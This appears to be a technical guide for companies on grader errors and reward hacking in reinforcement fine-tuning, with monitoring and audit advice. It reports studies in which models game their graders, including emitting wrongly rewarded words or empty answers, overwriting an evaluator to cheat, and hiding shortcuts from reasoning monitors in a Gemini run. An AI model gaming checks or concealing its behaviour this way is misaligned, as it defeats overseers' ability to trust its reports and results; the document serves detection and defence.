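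Other models and training settings tolerate less error. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions and still brought Qwen2.5-7B to 72.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their training penalized drift from the original model, while Rad and colleagues' experiments had no such penalty. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, the penalty prevents total collapse, but training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J moves that point towards worse answers, so longer training can't fully make up for a poor grader.

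### What wrong answer keys cost

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion. They started from an experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key that was supposed to be entirely wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was within 5% of that of a model trained on correct answers, which suggested that the quality of the key hardly mattered.

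Shao and colleagues collected answers from the model and kept as wrong those that a program marked as different from the reference answer. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the program failed to match the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the "wrong" answers with these lists, and removed 16.4% of the data. The earlier model had therefore been trained on thousands of correct answers labelled as wrong.

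With the remaining 12,769 wrong answers as the key, accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than with a correct key, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on problems from two American mathematics competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. However, the average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one, so a company that compared the keys by reward would have chosen the wrong key. The model matched the wrong answers easily because they were mistakes it already tended to make.

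Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to enterprise work. They took 600 items from BIRD, a public dataset of questions about databases with reference queries written by people. One researcher corrected each item and another checked the correction. They found faults in 372 items, or 62%. They then trained five models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected items. Accuracy on a corrected test set was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the originals. The errors were real human mistakes and the models were much larger than in the other experiments, so a company should give this result more weight than the ones with invented errors.

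### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the conflict comes from comparing results at different error rates. In Zhu and Kang's study, scores fell by about 10 points when every answer key was wrong, but by only 1.5 points when 10% were. In Plesner and colleagues' study, scores fell by less than 1 point at 10%, so the two studies are fairly close at low error rates.

The kind of error probably explains much of the rest. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is good, from systematic errors, which also depend on features of the prompt or the answer. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors every time a prompt came up, so a prompt with reversed grades in one pass usually had correct ones in the next. A wrong answer key produces systematic errors because it rejects every correct answer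 to the same prompt in every pass through the data.

A high average J can hide this. Suppose a model gives good answers 80% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts. One grader flips 10% of its grades at random. Another is perfect on 900 prompts but has a wrong key for the other 100, where it fails every good answer and passes three-quarters of the bad ones because they match the key:

| | Random errors | Wrong key on 100 prompts |
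|---|---|---|
| Overall false fail rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overall false pass rate | 10% | 7.5% |
| Overall J | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| J on 900 prompts | 0.80 | 1 |
| J on the other 100 | 0.80 | −0.75 |

The grader with the wrong answer keys has a slightly better overall J, but on 100 prompts it rewards only wrong answers, and more training makes the model more likely to give them. If the model never gives the answer in the wrong key, all its answers fail, so J on that prompt is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

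Gupta and Joshi also attribute the conflict to the kind of error, but the calculation for each prompt is an inference from Rad and colleagues' formula. Rad and colleagues applied the same error rates to every prompt, and Zhu and Kang didn't calculate J. Some evidence suggests that real graders' mistakes cluster by prompt. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), mistakes on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, though this may be partly because some prompts are harder to grade.

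Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared the two kinds of wrong key directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the correct keys. In one version, the new key was text that the model would almost never write, so J on those prompts was about zero. In the other, it was a wrong answer that the model had just given, so J was negative. The untrained model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests. After training, the averages were:

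| Share of wrong keys | Model never matches them | Model matches them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The results at 90% fit the explanation well. Eighty correct keys raised the score by 11 points when the other 720 taught the model nothing, but when the other 720 rewarded its mistakes, the model finished below its starting point. Between 30% and 70%, scores with the two kinds of wrong key differed by less than 2 points in mathematics, but by 5 to 8 points on tests of science and general knowledge. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary labelling mistakes, because Yang and colleagues always chose a wrong answer that the model was giving at that moment, whereas a person's mistake may be one that the model seldom makes.

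A negative J on one prompt also doesn't determine what the model learns about that prompt, because training on any prompt changes the same weights. With half the keys wrong, the model at first became more accurate even on the prompts with wrong keys, apparently because it was learning from the correct ones, and fell behind on those prompts only later. A few scattered wrong keys may therefore do little damage.

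### Where the explanation falls short

Zhu and Kang also trained a model using random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as answer keys. Almost no answers passed, correct or wrong, so J was very slightly below zero. If half the answers are bad and each bad one has a one in 1,000 chance of matching, the advantage gap is about −0.04, and the model should hardly change. But within two passes through the data, its accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's.

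So a J of zero or just below it can't explain the collapse by itself. Rare accidental matches may have contributed, though Zhu and Kang didn't test this explanation. They sampled 16 answers to each problem, so a single accidental match among them gets an advantage of +3.87, and this training run had no penalty for drifting from the original model.

Other experiments with a J of about zero had very different results. In Rad and colleagues' test, accuracy rose by 0.6 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that collapsed on random keys, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. Details of the training algorithm may also have strengthened habits the model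 already had. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

J is therefore a useful guide when it is clearly positive or negative, but when it is near zero, other influences can decide the result. So an improvement after training doesn't prove that the grader was good. A company can check by repeating the run with random rewards, or with a reward for correct format only. If the model improves just as much, the grader's judgement didn't cause the gain.

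Systematic errors can also change J during training, because the model may learn to avoid or trigger them. Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems. In one test, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so J began near zero. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it would have with a perfect grader. In another test, the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When it accepted them on only one side, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the trained model was worse, probably because it learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Error rates measured before training therefore don't reliably predict the result when the errors are systematic. False passes that a model learns to trigger are the most dangerous kind, and finding them requires checks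 during training.

### An experiment with real gaps in a test suite

Some systematic errors do very little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied unit tests that people use for training and that let some wrong programs pass. Before collecting the data, he set the main hypotheses and the size of loss that would count as important, so he couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

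Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks in two versions, running each five times. One version based the reward on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on a stricter set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same. The original tests gave an average reward 8.37 points higher, but the choice of tests made almost no difference to the model's ability. On 292 tasks kept out of training, the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable.

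The stricter tests were sometimes wrong too. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded and the stricter ones rejected. Only about 48% were wrong (95% confidence interval 36% to 61%). The others had failed for reasons such as a faulty test, an input that the task didn't allow, or a time limit. His estimate started at 69% and fell as he found more faults in the tests. A company that treats a stricter grader as the truth can therefore greatly overestimate how many wrong answers its usual grader passes.

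The false passes were concentrated in a few tasks. On 77 tasks that Zhang had identified as weak before training, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2% on the rest. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, the stricter tests rejected every program that had passed. The share of false passes didn't grow during training, although the model should have got worse at those tasks if J on each prompt alone determined what the model learned. The untrained model had already produced the same kinds of wrong result, and on the task with the most truly wrong programs, all 55 were different.

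Those mistakes may have had too little in common for the model to learn a general rule from them. An answer key that marks every story about Trump's territorial claims as relevant is more dangerous, because its errors all train the model to make the same mistake.

The experiment was small. The main runs lasted 400 steps, and Zhang repeated them on two other models, which had only 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. He then trained those two for 800 steps and again found no growth in false passes, although the data for one of them could not rule out a moderate increase. Larger models or longer training might exploit the same gaps more.

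### Correcting the reward for known errors

If a company knows its grader's error rates, it can try to remove their effect mathematically. The simplest correction is:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r - \text{false pass rate}}{J}$$

For the grader with a J of 0.45, a pass becomes 0.5/0.45 = +1.11 and a fail becomes −1.11. A good answer passes 95% of the time, so its reward averages 1. A bad answer passes half the time, so its reward averages 0. A perfect grader would give the same averages.

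The correction only increases the difference between the rewards for passes and fails, without identifying which passes are false. GRPO cancels that increase when it divides by the standard deviation, so researchers apply the correction after that step. Egashira and colleagues observe that one such method amounts to changing the size of the training steps. The correction also becomes unreliable when the grader is poor. With a J of 0.1, it multiplies every reward by ten, including the effects of chance.

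Gupta and Joshi report modest gains from such methods with real graders. Cai and colleagues developed a version that needs only the false fail rate, which they estimated during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second, small model. Their version added 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics, using error rates they estimated from labelled answers.

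Zhu and Kang found that changing the algorithm gave no consistent benefit when the errors came from wrong keys. They tried Cai and colleagues' method and four other changes with half the keys wrong, and all five models were still 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than one trained on correct keys. Cai and colleagues' method failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true share of wrong keys. On the database questions, it left models 5.1% to 16.3% behind. It probably failed because it uses one error rate for all prompts. If J is positive on most prompts and negative on some, larger steps also speed up learning in the wrong direction on the prompts where J is negative.

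Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) concludes from these results that changes to the algorithm can't yet compensate for bad data. The group sponsored Zhu and Kang's study, and its own relabelling project relied on the same view.

Yang and colleagues had more success by changing the keys. Their method tracks the model's most common answer to each prompt. If that answer stays the same and becomes more frequent over several passes through the data, it replaces the key. With half the keys wrong, the method raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9% when the model never matched the wrong keys, and from 35.5% to 41.9% when it did. More than 90% of the answers the method selected were correct. But when 90% of the keys were wrong and the model matched them, the score reached only 25.1%, about the same as before training.

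The method assumes that a model's most common answer is usually right. That is reasonable in mathematics but riskier when the key contains a company's own decisions. Most models would probably treat a SOC 2 report as proof of an outside audit. If Copernicus has decided otherwise, automatic replacement could gradually remove its policy from the key. It would be safer to send such prompts to an expert, who can decide whether the key or the model is wrong.

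When the main problem is false fails, a second check on rejected answers is simpler than any of these corrections. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which uses a small model to recheck each answer that a rule-based grader rejected. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. But the small model may approve some bad answers, so the company has to measure false passes again.

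Customers of hosted services can improve the grader or the key but generally can't change how the algorithm calculates advantages. They would need a service like Tinker to use the mathematical corrections.

### Deciding whether the errors are tolerable

None of these studies establishes a safe error rate. Zhu and Kang measured some loss even at 10%. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with model graders that were at least 92% accurate improved a model, while training with graders that were 81% accurate or less left it worse than before. A grader with 81% accuracy would normally have a positive J, so random errors should only have slowed the model's learning. Real graders' errors evidently do more harm than random errors at the same rate.

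A company can start by calculating the overall J and its confidence interval. For the grader with a 50% false pass rate, which experts tested on 160 good and 40 bad answers, the interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.61. J is therefore very likely positive on average, but the company still has to check whether it is negative on particular prompts.

To find prompts where the grader fails every good answer or passes bad answers more often than good ones, the company needs experts to grade several answers to each prompt. Grading eight answers to each of 50 prompts takes 400 judgements, or about 33 hours at five minutes each. Eight answers are too few to measure J precisely on one prompt, but they are enough to reveal most wrong answer keys.

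If even this takes too much expert time, the company can use a variant of Bridgewater's method. Before fine-tuning, the company samples 16 answers to each prompt from the model and sends an expert the prompts where the most common answer differs from the answer key. As with bought labels, the expert also has to check a random sample of the remaining prompts.

If a stricter but slower grader exists, the company can run both graders on those 16 answers and see where they disagree. Zhang's version of this check predicted fairly well which tasks would produce false passes during training (correlation 0.80). Fixing the tests for the worst 18 of his 250 tasks would have removed about half of the apparent false passes, though in some cases the stricter tests were the ones that needed fixing.

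## Spotting a model that has learned to exploit its grader

Some features make a grader pass a bad answer. If the model learns to produce one, its rewards rise while its answers get no better, or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a company has to look for it during the training run.

### How a wrongly rewarded feature spreads

For a feature to spread, some sampled answers must contain it, because the algorithm can only reinforce what the model writes. Those answers must also score higher on average than the others in their group. Each update then makes the feature more common, so more answers in later groups contain it and later updates can reinforce it again.

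Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this with a grader that passed every correct sum and also any answer containing a certain word. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, which began at 21% accuracy, and an OLMo model with 7 billion, which began at 16%:

| Word that the grader wrongly rewarded | Qwen's accuracy after training | OLMo's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
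| "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models changed their answers as well as adding the word. With "python", they learned to write something like a computer program and make up its output instead of working out the sum. "Certainly" tended to be followed by correct working, so accuracy rose at first. Once nearly every answer contained the word, all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the model stopped learning.

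The researchers then repeated the experiment with 51 short phrases. For each, they checked how common it was before training and whether the answers containing it were better or worse than average. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Answers containing it | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Better than average | 68% |
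| "add the first" | 5.1% | Better than average | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Worse than average | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Worse than average | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" was a sign of worse answers, but it was common enough to spread, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also a sign of worse answers, but it was rarer, and the model learned to do the arithmetic without it.

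A feature that the grader wrongly rewards does no harm if the model never produces it. Another Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the grader had been correct. How often the feature is rewarded also matters. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the model didn't exploit it and finished close to normal. Correct sums always earned a reward, so once the model got more than half of them right, trying to solve them probably earned more on average than writing "python".

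In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a model produced a feature by how often the grader wrongly passed it to predict which of the grader's faults the model would exploit first. Suppose 2% of answers have one feature and the grader wrongly passes 60% of them, while 0.5% have another and it wrongly passes 95% of those. Out of 1,000 answers, the first feature gets about 12 false passes and the second about 5. The first should therefore spread sooner, even though the grader wrongly passes a larger share of the answers with the second.

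The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with seven types of model grader and 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer. The product identified the first feature exploited in all 12 main runs where the model exploited the grader, while the false pass rate alone identified it in six. In a later run, a feature that the grader passed 30% of the time never spread, because the grader was already passing 26% of all answers.

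All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The vulnerable graders passed about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones. Under GRPO, a false pass therefore had about 2.6 times as much effect on the model's training on a hard problem as on an easy one.

These experiments probably make exploitation look more common than it is. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the 14 features in only 19 of 174,760 answers. It didn't exploit the grader within 300 steps on its own, so Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune it first on examples of these features. A company can still use the method on its own model by sampling a few thousand answers, having experts review those the grader passed, and checking which features recur among the false passes.

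### What happened with real graders

Models have also exploited graders without planted faults. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters trained against a grader with 72 billion. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the model's outputs became the same short phrase with no answer after it, even though the grader was about ten times larger than the model.

The collapse can also be quick. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports ten training runs on each of two sets of mathematics problems. On one set, five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Across all 20 runs, the grader wrongly passed 13,190 answers, of which 11,594 were empty. One run produced coherent solutions up to step 149 and empty ones by step 170, so a company that checked every 50 steps could have missed the whole change.

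*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that a more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. A program compared each answer with the key, and a small model grader rechecked the answers the program rejected. Fine-tuning this grader on labelled examples raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were also more likely to be correct. But about 450 steps into the model's training, the reward jumped while the score from GPT-4o, the reference grader, fell steeply. The model had learned to give meaningless answers that the fine-tuned grader accepted.

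The same grader without fine-tuning stayed in line with GPT-4o throughout, and the best model trained with it was more accurate, at 57.3% compared with 55.6%. This doesn't prove that the original grader was safe. When Lyu and colleagues trained a model that already produced such answers against each grader, the model exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs on hard problems and the original grader in one.

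Both of those graders are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues also tested a discriminative grader, which gives a verdict directly. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the model didn't exploit it. Lyu and colleagues also found no exploitation of a smaller discriminative grader. Huang and colleagues suggest that discriminative graders are harder to mislead because they don't write out reasoning that an answer could influence. But these graders only compare answers with a key, so the result may not hold for grading with rubrics.

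### Rubrics that reward more mistakes as training goes on

Exploitation is harder to notice with a rubric because the answers still look like answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and used three stronger models to check them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

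With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, wrong credits made up about 10% of all GPT-4o-mini's judgements on medical answers. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in medicine as much as the main 7-billion-parameter model did.

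About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, and another third to answers that implied the required point without stating it. Most of the rest went to answers on the right topic that made a different point. A company can make its rubric safer by splitting criteria that contain several requirements and specifying exactly what the answer must state.

Training in medicine still had problems with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to including something, and only 9% to being correct or leaving something out. The grader may have applied the rubric well, but the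 rubric omitted much of what makes an answer good.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long exploitation takes to start. They added a bonus to an ordinary grader's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. The model began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps in six of eight runs, and never did in the other two. Exploitation started sooner when the bonus rewarded features that good answers already tended to have. A 100-step pilot with no exploitation therefore doesn't show that a longer run will be safe.

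### Signals to watch during the run

The clearest sign is a reward that keeps rising after an independent score has stopped. In this invented example, experts grade a sample of answers every 100 steps:

| Step | Reward from the training grader | Score from experts | Average length in words | Answers with the same opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 120 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 125 | 5% |
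| 200 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 135 | 8% |
| 300 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 160 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 210 | 32% |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 280 | 58% |
| 600 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 350 | 81% |

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the model's score from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On scientific questions, its score from Claude fell from about 67% to 46%.

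A growing gap between the grader's score and the independent score is a warning sign. A steady gap is less worrying, since a lenient grader scores consistently higher. OpenAI's service also reports the reward on separate validation prompts, which shows whether the model has memorised the training prompts. This reward can't replace the independent score because it comes from the same grader, so exploitation raises it too.

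Experts are the best source for the independent score, but small samples can miss the early decline. If they grade pass or fail, 100 answers at each checkpoint are enough to detect the fall from 0.61 to 0.43 in the example, but distinguishing 0.61 from 0.58 takes about 2,000. A second model grader can provide more frequent scores. Yang and colleagues could afford Claude for periodic tests, although it cost 20 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the training grader. But the second grader may share the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained against one grader also learned to fool the stronger one meant to check them, so experts should still grade a few checkpoints.

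Other signals cost almost nothing, because the training logs already contain them. Each can also have a harmless cause:

| Signal | Possible sign of exploitation | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from each grader | One rises while the others stall | One part of the task is easier to learn |
| Answer length | Answers become much longer or shorter | The task needs more or less detail |
| Variety of answers | Unrelated prompts get the same opening or layout | The company wants a fixed format |
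| Grader errors | More answers that the grader can't process | An outage or a wrong setting |

Tracking each grader's scores separately matters because an average can hide a problem. Suppose Copernicus's score for explanations rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while its score for verdicts stays at 0.70. The combined reward rises from 0.65 to 0.80, although the model has become no better at deciding between "yes", "no" and "needs review". Either the explanations have improved or the model has found a way to raise their score without improving them, and the company has to read some of the explanations to find out which.

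A model's answers can become longer or shorter as it learns to exploit its grader. In Yang and colleagues' run on scientific questions, every answer late in training reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), training with only a safety reward cut a Llama model's average answer to ordinary questions from 444 tokens to 283 in one run and 183 in another.

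Researchers often measure the variety of a model's answers by entropy, which is high when many next words are likely and low when the model nearly always picks the same one. A company without access to entropy can count how many answers share their first ten words. Low variety doesn't always mean exploitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a code-editing model whose entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and whose outputs shrank to about four tokens. The model almost never solved the task, so it had too few passing answers to learn from. The company can tell the two problems apart by the reward, which rises if the model is exploiting the grader and stays near zero if it almost never succeeds.

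Grader errors may rise because they let the model avoid a failing grade, as invalid tool calls did at Cursor. OpenAI's service reported each grader's errors by type, which would make such a rise easy to spot.

Reading the answers is still necessary, even with these numbers. If 10% of high-scoring answers have a suspicious feature, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Wang and colleagues built a language model agent that reads the prompts, answers and scores in a training log and looks for the point where exploitation begins. Gupta and Joshi report that it flagged all six exploited runs.

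Companies that can see the model's word probabilities can also tell when to stop training without running the stronger graders. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. It stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger graders' scores peaked, though this doesn't show what went wrong.

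### Choosing a response

If the independent score falls while the reward rises, the company should pause the run and read the answers on which the two disagree. It can then go back to an earlier version, repair the grader, add another grader or limit how far the model may drift. There is little evidence for any of these remedies. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false passes during training, each on one task or a few models.

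Stopping early works if the company has saved a good checkpoint, a copy of the model from partway through training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the score on the HealthBench test peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. The company can recover that loss by going back to a checkpoint from near the peak, but it won't get the improvement that a better grader would have allowed.

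The training grader's score is a bad way to choose a checkpoint. OpenAI's service saved a checkpoint at each validation step and kept the three with the highest validation reward. In the invented example, it would have kept steps 400, 500 and 600 and discarded steps 200 and 300, which the experts rated highest. The same could have happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, where the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, long after the stronger graders' scores had peaked. OpenAI's customers could avoid this by pausing the job, which saved an extra checkpoint, and using an independent score to choose between checkpoints.

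**Repairing the grader** addresses the cause, but fixing one fault may only expose the next. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one feature blocked by a rule, and the model exploited a different feature each time. In the two runs that blocked the feature the model had originally exploited first, finding another to exploit took only 10 and 20 steps longer than in the original runs. Broader repairs do better. *AdvJudge-Zero* tested a grader fine-tuned to reject many kinds of misleading output. Gupta and Joshi report that this fine-tuning cut the average number of false passes from 655 per run to 42 and prevented all eight collapses caused by false passes. Even so, a new search found outputs that the repaired graders accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

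If the rubric is at fault, the company has to change its criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise errors and irrelevant material, though they didn't test this. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training, which avoids wasting a run.

After a repair, training should resume from a checkpoint where the exploited feature was still rare. The experts in the invented example rate steps 200 and 300 equally, but step 200 is the safer choice because only 8% of its answers share an opening, compared with 15% at step 300. If the repair is incomplete, the model will take longer to exploit the remaining flaw from step 200 than from step 300.

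**Adding a second grader** can help even if the company uses it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty grader with a perfect one on every tenth step, and most runs that had plateaued now learned normally, though more slowly. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use the perfect grader on every second step. In most cases the model kept the wrongly rewarded feature but learned to combine it with correct working.

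Experts are too slow to serve as the second grader. At five minutes an answer, they would need about 213 hours to grade ten steps of 256 answers each, as in that experiment. A stronger model is more practical but won't be perfect. The second grader can also measure something the first one leaves out. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, answers shortened less in the runs that apparently added a helpfulness reward to the safety reward, to 307 and 316 tokens, than in those with the safety reward alone.

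Yang and colleagues tried a cheaper variant that uses one grader but ignores a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward only some of the time. With half the criteria left out, the average score from Claude late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The best checkpoints differed much less, at 69.8% compared with 67.5% in science and 31.5% compared with 31.2% in medicine. The method therefore helps mainly when a company trains for too long.

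**Limiting drift from the starting model**, usually with a penalty like the one in RLHF, has the least direct evidence. Gupta and Joshi don't list it among the defences researchers have tested against exploitation, and the evidence they report on the penalty concerns random errors. Wang and colleagues say their training method includes such a penalty, and their model still exploited six of eight planted faults, but they didn't compare this result with training without the penalty.

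A standard calculation shows what to expect. If training continues until reward and penalty balance, the odds of an answer having some feature become:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\Delta r / \beta}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the extra reward that the feature earns and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 20% of the untrained model's answers are good and 1% contain a feature that fools the grader, and that each earns an extra 0.5. Treating the two separately gives:

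| Strength of the penalty ($\beta$) | Good answers after training | Answers with the exploited feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 60% |

GRPO rescales rewards, so the actual numbers would differ, but the trade-off is the same. A strong penalty keeps a rare feature rare but also prevents much of the improvement the company wanted. The penalty gives less protection if the feature is already common before training, which is another reason to check the untrained model's answers for false passes.

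## Auditing the feedback pipeline

An audit is a planned check of the answer key, rubric and grader against records of which versions a training run used. Without those records, it is hard to find out why the reward and the experts' scores diverged during the run. A company should carry out an audit before training, after any change to the grader, and before the trained model reaches users.

### What an audit covers

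Gupta and Joshi distinguish four places where errors enter: the reference labels, the program that extracts and compares answers, the grader itself, and any access that lets the model change the grader. A company's audit also has to cover the people who supply and change these parts:

| Part | What the auditor checks | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Do they still resemble what users ask? | All of them come from a questionnaire that customers no longer send |
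| Raters | Who graded, with what training, and with what interest in the result? | A team leader graded her own team's model |
| Labels | Who set each entry, and has the policy behind it changed? | The key says "needs review", but the new policy mentions a penetration test |
| Criteria | Which version did the run use, and who approved it? | An engineer changed how the scores combine |
| Grader version | Which model, instructions and settings? | The provider updated the model without changing its name |
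| Code that passes scores to training | Which text does the grader read, and does its score arrive unchanged? | The program can't read "0,75" and records a zero |
| Access rights | Who, or what, can change any of the above? | The agent in training can edit its own tests |

Even simple grading code needs an audit, because its settings can greatly affect the grades. Gupta and Joshi describe a check of programs that compare mathematical answers with a key. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in a different form, and two configurations of one program disagreed on half of them. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. A company that used it to grade invoice totals would reward a model for answering €12,501 when the correct total was €12,500.

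The company can easily find faults like these by sending a few dozen answers whose correct reward it already knows through the whole pipeline and comparing the rewards that reach the training algorithm with the expected ones. The test answers can include some with odd spacing or a missing field.

Access rights matter most when the model is an agent that edits files. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the tasks. Its first attempts to cheat had failed, and it had stopped trying for a while, so a period without cheating attempts in the logs doesn't prove that the model can't alter the grader. In another study, closing loopholes in the graders for tool-using agents cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without making the agents worse at their tasks.

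### A penalty on the wrong text

The auditor also has to check which text affects the reward, because even a leading developer has got this wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied that penalty to the model's written reasoning, which developers read partly to see whether the model is cheating.

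*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. A company that only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start.

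In a comparable run that no longer exposed the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Other companies could easily make the same mistake, since a grader that receives the whole response may receive the reasoning too. To check, the auditor can submit the same final answer several times with different reasoning. If the reward consistently depends on the reasoning, the grader has access to it.

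### The record for each reward

An auditor should be able to pick any reward and reconstruct how it came about. For one answer to Copernicus's question about audits and penetration tests, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Question 114, from a customer's questionnaire of March 2026 |
| Model | Checkpoint at step 200 |
| Model's full response | Reasoning, verdict and explanation |
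| Text that the grader received | Verdict and explanation only |
| Answer key | Version 7: "needs review", an adjudicated label from two security experts |
| Rubric | Version 4, approved by the head of security on 2 November |
| Grader | Exact model version, instructions and sampling settings |
| Grader's full output | "0.75: does not mention SOC 2" |
| Scores | Verdict 1, explanation 0.75 |
| Reward that reached training | 0.875 |
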